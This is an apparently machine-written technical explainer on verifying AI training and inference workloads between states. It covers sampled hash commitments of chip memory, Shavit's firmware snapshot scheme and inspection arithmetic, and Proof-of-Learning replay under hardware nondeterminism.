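# Recording and sampling computations on AI chips so that workloads can be checked afterwards

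## What it means to record a computation and check it later

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used in AI. NVIDIA's H100 is one example. Companies train and run the most advanced models on thousands of these chips at a time. Governments may agree on rules for this work, such as requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are calculating. One proposal is for the chip, or a device beside it, to record a small sample of what the chip does, so that an inspector can later check the owner's account of that work.

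No complete system for recording AI computations and checking them later appears to be in use. The field consists of proposals, partial prototypes and laboratory experiments. Throughout this work, a "prover" operates the chips and wants to show what it used them for, and a "verifier" checks the prover's account. The verifier may be a regulator, another state or an inspectorate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, takes both terms from computer security. Much of the difficulty is that the prover will not let the verifier read everything, because its models, data and code are among its most valuable possessions.

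### What there is to record

An accelerator runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results. A kernel reads blocks of numbers from HBM, spreads the arithmetic over thousands of parallel units and writes back a new block, which another kernel then processes.

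Nearly all AI computation is matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which it accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. This makes a verifier's work harder, because one multiplication reveals very little about the purpose of the whole computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that each chip in a large job may appear, on its own, to be doing standard matrix multiplications. To understand the job, a verifier has to know how data moves between the chips.

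Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a small processor, open to inspection, to each accelerator inside a tamper-protected enclosure, and they go through what it could measure:

- **Memory contents.** A copy of HBM shows the state of the work, including the weights and the shape of the model.
- **Operations.** The kernels sent to the chip show what it was told to do, which is informative only if the verifier trusts the chip to execute them faithfully.
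- **Data crossing a link.** Traffic between chips shows how the parts of a distributed job fit together.
- **Telemetry.** Counters of arithmetic operations or memory use, and readings of electrical power, describe how busy the chip was.

Telemetry takes little storage and reveals few secrets because it describes activity and leaves out the data, but this also means it proves little. A power reading is hard to falsify without physical work on the machine, whereas the operator of the host computer can reset or forge the chip's own counters, according to Monfared and colleagues. Memory contents and link traffic can prove far more, but their volume is enormous and they expose the information the prover wants to protect.

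### Why nobody can keep everything

The volume of data depends on the speed of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne give round figures for the H100. The daily totals below are those figures multiplied by 86,400 seconds, assuming that each connection runs at full rate all day.

| Connection | Rate | One chip, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to HBM | about 3 TB/s | about 259 PB |
| NVLink, to neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB/s | about 78 PB |
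| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 11 PB |

A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes, so a single chip's memory traffic alone would fill about 259,000 one-terabyte drives a day. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device copying traffic from a link would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. They infer that such a device must sample at random, process the data as it passes, or do both.

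Processing all the data on the fly is also computationally demanding. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink traffic and 0.5% for PCIe traffic. Encryption differs from recording, but the estimate gives an idea of how much computing power it takes to process every byte. It also explains why designers are drawn to the slower links further from the processor, even though less of the work is visible there.

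Most of this data traffic is repetitive, however. A chip reads the same weights from memory repeatedly, and the starting weights, code and input data determine all of the traffic, apart from small rounding differences. A useful record can therefore be far smaller than the traffic itself. It has to fix a few points in the computation firmly enough that the prover must later explain them.

### One snapshot, from recording to replay

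Petrie and Aarne describe a simple scheme for this, which they credit to earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. Suppose a company declares that it spent March training a certain model. At a random moment on 14 March, protected hardware on one of the chips computes a hash commitment from the contents of the chip's memory and stores it. A hash commitment is a short code, typically 32 bytes however large the data it is computed from. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same code. If the data are hard to guess, nobody can recover them from the code. The company keeps the copy of the memory itself, so no secret data leave its premises.

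In the summer, the verifier asks the company for the data behind the hash of 14 March. The company supplies the copy and a training transcript, which contains the settings, the ordered training data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved states of the model) that show how the weights were produced. The handover and the checks can take place inside a trusted cluster, a sealed set of computers that both sides accept and that releases only the verdict. The verifier first hashes the copy and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, the copy is what the chip held at that moment. The verifier then replays the training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, running the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the resulting weights match those in the snapshot.

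The replay has to compare the numbers themselves, because comparing hashes would fail even for an honest company. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An accelerator adding millions of numbers in parallel does not always add them in the same order. This nondeterminism does not harm the model, but it changes the hash completely, so the verifier must either force a fixed order or decide how large a difference to tolerate.

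A hash prevents later changes to a record, but it does not show that the record was true to begin with. If the company's own software had computed the hash, the company could have committed to an invented memory state and defended it consistently from then on. This is why the example requires protected hardware. Replay provides some independent protection, since the invented state would still need a transcript that leads to it. But Baker and colleagues stress that reproducing a result is only half of the proof, because the verifier also needs grounds to believe that the prover could not feasibly have produced the same transcript without doing the work. They consider it unclear which extra checks would be enough.

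### Which questions a record can answer

Even a perfect check on the company's March training run would leave a good deal open. The company might have trained a second model at night, or in another building. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions, which together cover every large-scale use of AI chips:

1. Was the declared work really run as declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
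3. Did the known chips do anything large that nobody declared?
4. Are there large collections of chips that nobody declared?

Records are most directly useful for checking whether the declared work was run, which is what the snapshot and replay test. They also help with checking compliance, indirectly but importantly. A safety test is worthless if the prover submits a well-behaved model and deploys a different one, and a record can link the tested model to the model that ran on the chips. Records can't establish whether the safety test itself measures anything worthwhile.

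Undeclared work on known chips is harder to check for, because the verifier is trying to show that no such work happened. Samples help if they can be taken from any chip at any time, because a snapshot that matches no declared job needs an explanation. The usual complement to sampling is compute accounting, which means adding up the chip time of all verified work to see how much is left unexplained.

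Records do not help against hidden chips, because a chip unknown to the verifier has either no trusted recorder or one that nobody reads. To address hidden chips, Baker and colleagues turn to tracking chips from the factory onwards, whistleblowers, national intelligence, and chips that refuse to run without approval. They add that a prover intent on cheating will exploit whichever of the four questions the verifier is worst at answering, so the chance of catching the prover is roughly the chance of catching it on that question. If undeclared data centres are easy to build, an agreement could therefore be nearly worthless even with excellent logging in declared ones.

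### How many checks are enough

Sampling sounds like a concession, but the arithmetic is kinder than one might expect. Suppose a share *p* of the records is false. A check on one record drawn at random misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier makes *k* independent draws, all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

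If a prover misreports 0.1% of its records and a verifier checks 3,200 records chosen at random, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, provided the total is large compared with the sample, so ten million records need no more checks than one million.

The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of false records the verifier wants to be able to detect. For a 95% chance of detection, 29 checks are enough if one record in ten is false, 299 if one in a hundred is, about 3,000 if one in a thousand is, and about 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. If a prover needs only one false record in a million, 3,200 checks would miss the falsehood more than 99% of the time. This is one reason Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and accept that sampling methods may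 fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Shavit used the same kind of reasoning in 2023 to calculate how many chips an inspectorate would have to examine.

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict the sample. If it can, it need only keep the sampled records accurate, and the verifier will find nothing in 3,200 checks, however much the prover has falsified elsewhere. The prover must therefore commit to its records before the verifier chooses which to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover submit hashes of all its data and the verifier choose among them without seeing the data, so that the prover has to store only the chosen items. They also warn that a prover that learns the choice while work is still under way may be able to adapt to it.

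The formula also assumes that checks make no errors, so that every false record drawn is exposed. If a check recognises a false record only half the time, the effective share falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the 96% chance of detection in the example drops to about 80%. False alarms may be worse for an agreement between states. If rounding differences cause one honest record in a thousand to fail its replay, 3,200 checks on a wholly honest prover will produce about three alarms, the same number expected from perfect checks on a prover who has falsified 0.1% of records. The verifier could not tell the two provers apart by counting alarms. How closely an honest replay can match the original is therefore as important as the number of replays.

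### What exists today

Hardware now on the market lacks the protected recorder that the snapshot example assumed. Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current commercial GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator) have no tamper-evident or trustworthy means of monitoring use, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. NVIDIA does sell a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects data during processing and lets a chip sign statements about the software loaded on it. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been using features of this kind to build signed records of training. Petrie and Aarne think such records could come into use fairly quickly and might be good enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with free physical access to the machines, which is what the prover would be in a treaty between rival powers.

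Existing rules rely on audits by oversight bodies and on developers' reports about their own systems. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that is not an official UN position, describes such measures in the EU, the United States and China. It mentions no rule that requires chip-level logs, but it is short and was not meant as a survey of the law.

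Opinions differ on how far off a working system is. The Board found no consensus that hardware could do this job between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first, though they thought physical inspection could often substitute for missing technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. These judgements are not fully independent, because Scher, Aarne and one of Baker's co-authors are also among Harack's co-authors, and Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert roundtable behind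 the Board's brief. Their shared view that a few years of work might suffice is the informed opinion of a small, overlapping group, and nobody has yet tested it by building such a system.

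## Snapshots of model weights saved by the chip's firmware

The March example assumed a protected recorder that nobody yet sells. The proposal behind it gives the job to firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls it beneath the owner's own programs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could find out whether anyone had trained a model in breach of an agreed rule without having to read every company's data. (Chinchilla is a language model that the company DeepMind published in 2022.)

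He assumes a prover that would break the rule, but only if it could still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's task much easier. A prover that refuses an inspection arouses suspicion, so the system has to make cheating detectable but doesn't have to prevent it.

### What happens on the chip

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 GB, ten times the 80 GB of an H100. Developers therefore cut the weights into shards and give each chip one shard, which the chip updates after every step of training. Shavit's firmware records that shard:

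1. At every tick of the chip's clock there is a very small probability that the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that briefly freezes the running program.
2. During the freeze, the chip sends a copy of its weight shard to the host computer, which saves it in the owner's long-term storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same regions of memory. This is cheap if it can use the chip's own arithmetic units.
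4. The firmware either stores the hash on the chip, in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. With a server, the chip resumes work only after the server has acknowledged receipt. Storage on the chip suits data centres that have no connection to outside networks.
5. Later, an inspector reads the hashes from randomly chosen chips and asks the owner for the data behind them.

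The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could make sure the memory held something harmless when each snapshot was taken. If the chip takes a snapshot with the same small probability at each tick, the time since the last snapshot doesn't help predict the next one. This is a Poisson process, so if a chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the probability that it takes none in *t* days is exp(−*ft*). Shavit also considered having a central server request snapshots, which might allow fewer of them, but the prover could then take the server's signal as a warning.

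Taking fewer snapshots would reduce delays. The chips in a training run work in step, so freezing one to take a snapshot can hold up all the others. If 16,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days on average, some chip in the run will freeze about once a minute.

### Why one shard is enough

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. Even with each number rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so two different training runs will not produce the same one by chance. The run's settings, the random seed that fixed the starting weights, and the training data in their exact order almost entirely determine the shard a chip holds, and nondeterminism accounts for the rest.

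The verifier learns nothing from the shard alone, without knowing the rest of the model or even how many other shards there are. The shard is useful because the owner must then produce a training transcript that leads to the weights in it. If only the true transcript does so, the owner must disclose the data, settings and full weights of the whole run to account for a fragment from one chip. Shavit calls it plausible that a convincing false transcript would be very hard to construct, but leaves the proof as an open problem.

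### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need a list of chips to choose from at random. Shavit wants governments to track each chip from the factory to its final owner and record its serial number in a shared directory, which they would update when chips are resold or damaged. He thought this feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make the necessary chips.

From this list the verifier draws *s* chips in each monitoring period. Shavit's formula for *s* is

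*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *x*)] × (*T*ₘ / *T*), where *x* = [*H* / (*aTC*)] × [1 − exp(−*fT*ₘ)].

It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of rounded numbers. The table's last column gives the values for one row of Shavit's results, with the run spread over a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be found |
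| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Amount of training that counts as large, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (H100) |
| *C* | Chips that the prover owns | 100,000 |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *x* | Probability that one randomly drawn chip gives the run away | 0.00298 |

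This formula is derived like the earlier one for sampling records, except that *p* is now the probability of detection. Dividing *H* by *aT* gives the smallest number of chips that can finish the run in time, and dividing again by *C* gives their share of the prover's stock. A chip that took part provides evidence of the run only if it took a snapshot, and the probability of at least one snapshot in a monitoring period is 1 − exp(−*fT*ₘ). Multiplying the share by this probability gives *x*. The verifier draws *s* chips in each of *T*/*T*ₘ periods, and all the draws miss with probability (1 − *x*) to the power *sT*/*T*ₘ. Setting that equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *s* gives the formula.

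In the example, the run needs 9.9 × 10²⁴ / 8.64 × 10¹⁹, or about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of taking at least one in thirty days, so *x* is 0.298%. Dividing the logarithm of 0.1 (−2.303) by the logarithm of 1 − *x* (−0.00299) gives 771 inspections a year, or about 63 in each period. This is the figure in Shavit's table.

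If the prover does the whole run in one 30-day period, it needs about 3,800 chips, and the exact formula gives 758 inspections a year. The two results are close because ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x* when *x* is small. With that approximation, *T* cancels and the formula gives about 772 inspections a year however long the run lasts. Shavit checked more generally whether a prover could improve its chances by distributing the work differently over chips and time, and found it could gain very little.

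The number of inspections needed each year is proportional to the stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. Taking snapshots daily instead of every ten days would lower the number only from 771 to about 730, whereas taking them every hundred days would raise it to about 2,800. The formula assumes that every chip works at its full rated speed. Chips in real runs work more slowly, so those runs need more chips and are easier to find.

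A snapshot taken before a training run reaches the threshold *H* doesn't prove a violation, since the prover might have stopped the run there. Shavit therefore counts only snapshots taken after that point and guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least 2*H*, a limit that the table of results doesn't show. To catch a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, the verifier would have to halve *H* and make about 1,540 inspections a year. Shavit adds that missing a violation of less than double the limit may matter little, because models improve slowly with added computation.

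Frontier runs have since grown much larger, which helps the verifier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. If *H* is set at that level and the world has 10 million H100-class chips, the formula gives about 1,500 inspections a year, or about 3,000 after halving *H* to catch the run by its end. Ten million may now be too low, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Treating each as one H100 would double both inspection figures.

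### How many inspectors that takes

Shavit compared the staff his scheme would need with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He assumed that there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and that inspectors had to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days with 90% probability. This would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors would be needed, slightly fewer than the 280 the agency had in 2021.

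The least certain figure in this estimate is the 1,000 chips a year per inspector, or about four every working day. For each chip, the inspector has to confirm that the serial number matches the one drawn, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit expected that bringing the chips to a central site would make this pace easier, and noted that they usually sit in servers that staff can remove. An owner who does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre could take out the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. He also recommended that companies practise such inspections to get better estimates of the cost. The 232 people would only examine chips, and checking the transcripts would be extra work. But even if each inspector managed only 100 chips a year, about 30 people could do the 3,000 inspections for a run of Grok 4's size, so the number of staff is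 not an obstacle to policing the very largest runs.

### Keeping the owner from replacing the firmware

A chip's owner could load different firmware that takes no snapshots. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that the chip start only with firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and that the manufacturer sign only versions that log snapshots. NVIDIA once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The chip must also block a return to older signed versions from before logging began, and it must report its firmware version long before any inspection so that an owner cannot install the right one at the last minute.

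Parts of this scheme already exist, but the logging does not. NVIDIA burns secret keys into each H100 at the factory, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari classes the whole scheme, including the verification of transcripts, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

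Signatures are not enough against a state, which has unlimited physical access to its own chips. Shavit therefore relies on later inspections to catch tampering, since most attacks on the hardware require physical changes to the chip that would be very hard to hide, particularly if the manufacturer adds tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors already sample enough chips to include at least one from every large run, so their sample should also include at least one that the prover has altered.

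That last step depends on how well inspectors recognise tampering. If they miss half of the altered chips, the verifier needs twice as many inspections. Ansari agrees that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with, which is also the IAEA's approach to nuclear material. Ansari rates physical inspection as the only verification method that governments could use now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

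When the verifier is another state, it may also suspect the manufacturer, which writes the firmware and could build in a secret way for its own government to switch off logging. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the chip's security components so that both sides can examine it. Google's OpenTitan project has done so, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to integrate another open design, Caliptra. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, and Shavit's proposal does not cover supply-chain attacks.

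### Chips and programs that do not fit the scheme

Even firmware that works as intended needs a way to locate the weights, because different training programs put them in different regions of memory and nothing in the memory marks them. Shavit proposes two solutions. In the first, the firmware saves the regions that the owner says contain the weights, together with the compiled program running on the chip. The verifier can later compare that program with the owner's source code to check where the weights were. The comparison would have to take place in a trusted cluster, since owners will not hand over source code. In the second, a server that the verifier trusts would examine and sign every program before the chip may run it, much as Apple approves apps for its phones. This is more reliable, but it gives the verifier a say over each piece of software the owner writes.

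Other scientific work on AI chips, such as climate modelling, is a harder problem. A climate model has no weights to save, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell it from training. He suggests that all chips might occasionally save both memory and code so that inspectors can classify the jobs afterwards, or that compilers for other scientific software might sign their output. He concludes that some chips must be exempt from logging until something like this works. He would also like to exempt chips for teaching and small research projects, where the burden would be disproportionate.

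These exemptions weaken the scheme more than any other concession Shavit makes, because the guarantee then covers only the chips the prover has agreed to have monitored. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 15,900 H100s for a year at full speed, or 0.16% of 10 million chips. Exempting 1% would leave enough unmonitored chips for six such runs. Shavit hopes that verifiers will press owners to enrol more chips over time. He also hopes that exempt chips could be wired so that they cannot join a large run, but he does not say how to verify the wiring.

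Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else, and using cameras and visits to check the arrangement. The verifier would not need to see any code. They consider this among the most effective measures available if governments needed verification soon, but warn that changes in how developers train models could defeat it. Ansari reports that such changes are already under way, with start-ups having trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but the trend makes an exemption based on slow connections less safe each year.

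By default, the scheme does not cover older chips. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer, faster ones appeared. Until then, the scheme cannot promise to detect training runs below a certain size, because anyone might do that much training on old chips. Of the 20.2 million chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. All of these figures are large compared with 15,900.

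Waiting for new chips to replace those without logging would be slow, because every chip sold without it adds to the stock to be replaced. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, a programme begun in 2026 would reach broad coverage in 2031 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart expect that fitting existing chips with an enclosed processor, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, would be much easier than redesigning the chips, and so might be faster.

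A run is harder to detect when several owners share it. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each split the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP equally. A verifier that audits only one of them, with 771 inspections a year, has about a 21% chance of finding the run, instead of 90%. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single prover with one worldwide stock of chips. With 771 inspections at each of the ten companies, the chance returns to 90%. This requires far more inspections in total and a verifier with access to every country involved, so he considers it practical only for the largest runs.

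*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on machines spread around the world. Each machine that generates training examples first hashes the weights it has downloaded and compares the result with a reference hash from the machines that do the training. The participants wanted to cooperate, and this check is meant to keep corrupted weights out of the run. A verifier that held the same list of reference hashes could also recognise the run's weights on any participant's hardware, whoever owned it.

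### What reinforcement learning and inference have changed

Shavit made his proposal conditional on the most capable models continuing to need very large training runs. Such runs continue, but training compute is now a weaker indicator of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers make a finished model more capable during use, or inference, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute during inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

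Lowering the threshold would, however, require an inspectorate to carry out many more inspections. With 10 million H100s, the formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 764,000 for 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring inside declared data centres still works as the threshold falls, because each chip is monitored individually, though they expect enforcement to cost more as more actors become able to break the rules. Their argument is reasonable for logging, but physical inspection relies on finding, by chance, a chip that was used in a violation, and a smaller run uses fewer chips.

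More of the computation in training now goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour high-scoring ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to about 28% for those with 680 million. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so this estimate supports the direction of the trend but is little evidence of the present share.

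Reinforcement learning divides a run between chips that update the weights and chips that only generate answers. Snapshots still work on the generating chips, which also hold the model, but the owner may find them harder to explain. *ModelLess* (2026) describes how the trainer sends new weights to these chips at every step, with no storage system keeping a copy. A snapshot may therefore capture a version of the model that the owner can reproduce only by replaying the steps since the last checkpoint. The run also generates its own training data. One of Shavit's safeguards was for the owner to commit to the data before training begins, and he conceded that he did not see how to extend it to data generated during the run.

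Inference is in one respect easier to check than training, because a deployed model's weights do not change. Rounding differences therefore cannot build up, and a hash of the weights on the chip can exactly match the hash of the declared model if both use the same format. Shavit mentions inference as a straightforward extension of his method, and Baker and colleagues explain in more detail how checks designed for training could cover large-scale deployment. A forbidden model in wide use would also be on many more chips than were used to train it, which gives inspectors more chances to find it. The snapshot would identify the model but would not record what users had asked it to do.

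## Replaying parts of a training run to explain a snapshot

A verifier needs the training transcript to check whether a run broke a rule, because neither the hash of a snapshot nor the shard of weights behind it shows this. A rule might limit the computation that goes into a model or forbid certain training data, and nobody can tell from the weights whether a run complied. The verifier also cannot try possible runs until one gives the right hash, because a hash does not show how close a guess is. The verifier must therefore be able to tell a true transcript from an invented one.

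*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that checked every developer's models by retraining them from the beginning would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Most proposals therefore rerun only small parts of the training.

### Retraining between two checkpoints

Jia and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2021 under the name Proof-of-Learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, since its trainer can produce the history of the weights and a thief cannot. Shavit describes the procedure as follows:

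1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps (*W*₀, *W*ₖ, *W*₂ₖ and so on), together with the settings and the exact order of the data.
2. The verifier checks that *W*₀ looks random, as the starting weights of a new model should.
3. The verifier chooses several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊ₖ.
4. For each pair, it loads *W*ᵢ, trains for *k* steps on the recorded data and obtains its own result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ.
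5. It accepts the segment if ‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖₂ < ε.

The expression in the last step is ordinary distance, extended from three dimensions to billions. The verifier subtracts each weight from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The tolerance ε allows for nondeterminism. The optimiser is the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight. The checkpoints must also include its state, because that state carries information over from earlier steps.

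If a run has 1,000 segments of equal length, rerunning ten of them costs about 1% of the original training.

It is hard to choose one value of ε for a whole run, because the weights move much further in some segments than in others. Choi and colleagues therefore use a relative error from later work on Proof-of-Learning:

error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖₂ / [½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖₂ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖₂)].

Here *W*ᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *W*ᵢ is the checkpoint the prover reported at the end, and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's result. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01. A segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Raising ε reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a dishonest prover to pass the check.

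### Why an honest replay misses the mark

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how a tiny rounding difference can grow. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order gives 23.3828144. Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.3828125, about two millionths less.

Now suppose the program stores the result in 16 bits. The nearest available values are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125. The first sum is just above the midpoint, so the computer rounds it up to 23.390625. The second is exactly at the midpoint, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 23.375. This one rounding makes the difference between the sums about 8,000 times larger, and a training run contains an enormous number of such roundings, each affecting later steps.

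Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders because they vary in how many computing units they have and how they divide large multiplications among them. Delays in reaching memory also change the order. A developer can force a fixed order on one type of GPU, but this slows the computation somewhat. Srivastava and colleagues found that the usual settings for this did not make three types of GPU produce the same results, even with the same software and random seed.

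They solved the problem by recording how the prover rounds. The prover trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate operation, such as one layer of the model. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the extra digits, which the rounding removes. But when a result is near the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers, one GPU may round up and the other down, so the prover logs the direction and the verifier copies it.

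Copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If a result almost equals a 32-bit number, one GPU may compute a value just below that number and round up to it, while the other computes a value just above it. If the second GPU copied the first and rounded up, it would get the next 32-bit number instead. The prover therefore logs a direction only if the result is further than a set threshold from the nearest 32-bit number.

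Srivastava and colleagues used this method to obtain identical weights on an NVIDIA A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned (trained further on new data) GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. A model with 400 billion weights has about 3,400 times as many weights as GPT-2.

Exact agreement lets the two sides compare hashes instead of weights. Each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing those hashes in pairs until one is left. If the final hashes differ, the two sides work back down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to rerun only the stretch of training that led to that checkpoint. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that Proof-of-Learning would take more than 140 times as much storage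 if it compared the weights at every step, and would still make some errors.

To replay a run using logged rounding decisions, the verifier must repeat the entire run in more precise arithmetic than the model needs. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this has 4.75 times the computing overhead of its own method, which tolerates small differences, and needs about 1,150 times as much storage. Exact replay across chip types is possible, but it looks far too expensive for a large run. A trusted cluster with the same type of chip as the prover's could avoid much of this cost by forcing a fixed order of operations.

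### When the owner is the forger

Proof-of-Learning protects the trainer of a model from a thief. A verifier of AI rules has to suspect the trainer, who knows exactly how the run went and may want to hide it. Shavit therefore defined a stricter problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution consists of a procedure for training and reporting, which the prover follows, and a test for the verifier. It has to meet these conditions:

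- The test accepts a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- A transcript counts as a spoof if someone would have to insert or delete at least δ₃ data points to turn the true one into it, or if its settings differ from the true ones by at least δ₄ on an agreed measure.
- No procedure that takes less than time *F* can turn the true transcript into a spoof that the test accepts with a probability above 1 − δ₂.
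- The test itself takes at most time *J*.

A good solution has a small *J* and a large *F*. It is harder to find than a solution for Proof-of-Learning, which has to hold only against forgeries that take less computation than the training did. The forger in that case is a thief who has only the finished weights and the unordered data. Shavit's prover has the true transcript and might be willing to use twice the original computation to hide a forbidden run. The verifier also holds only one shard, so a false transcript could lead to a model that differs everywhere else. Shavit argues informally that this would not help a forger much, but does not prove it.

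Several groups have shown that the original Proof-of-Learning test accepts some false transcripts. Most proposed fixes restrict what the prover can choose or when.

Shavit suggests that the chip's firmware log a hash of the settings and training data before the run starts. At that point the prover cannot know which weights the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it cannot fit a false dataset to them. He would also require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can then recompute the starting weights, so the prover cannot report one long run as several short ones.

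Choi and colleagues combine the two ideas by deriving the seed from the training data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training texts, ∘ means joining end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the texts. If the prover later changes a single character in one text, it gets a different seed and an unrelated order, which will not fit the checkpoints. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes of the texts without reading them.

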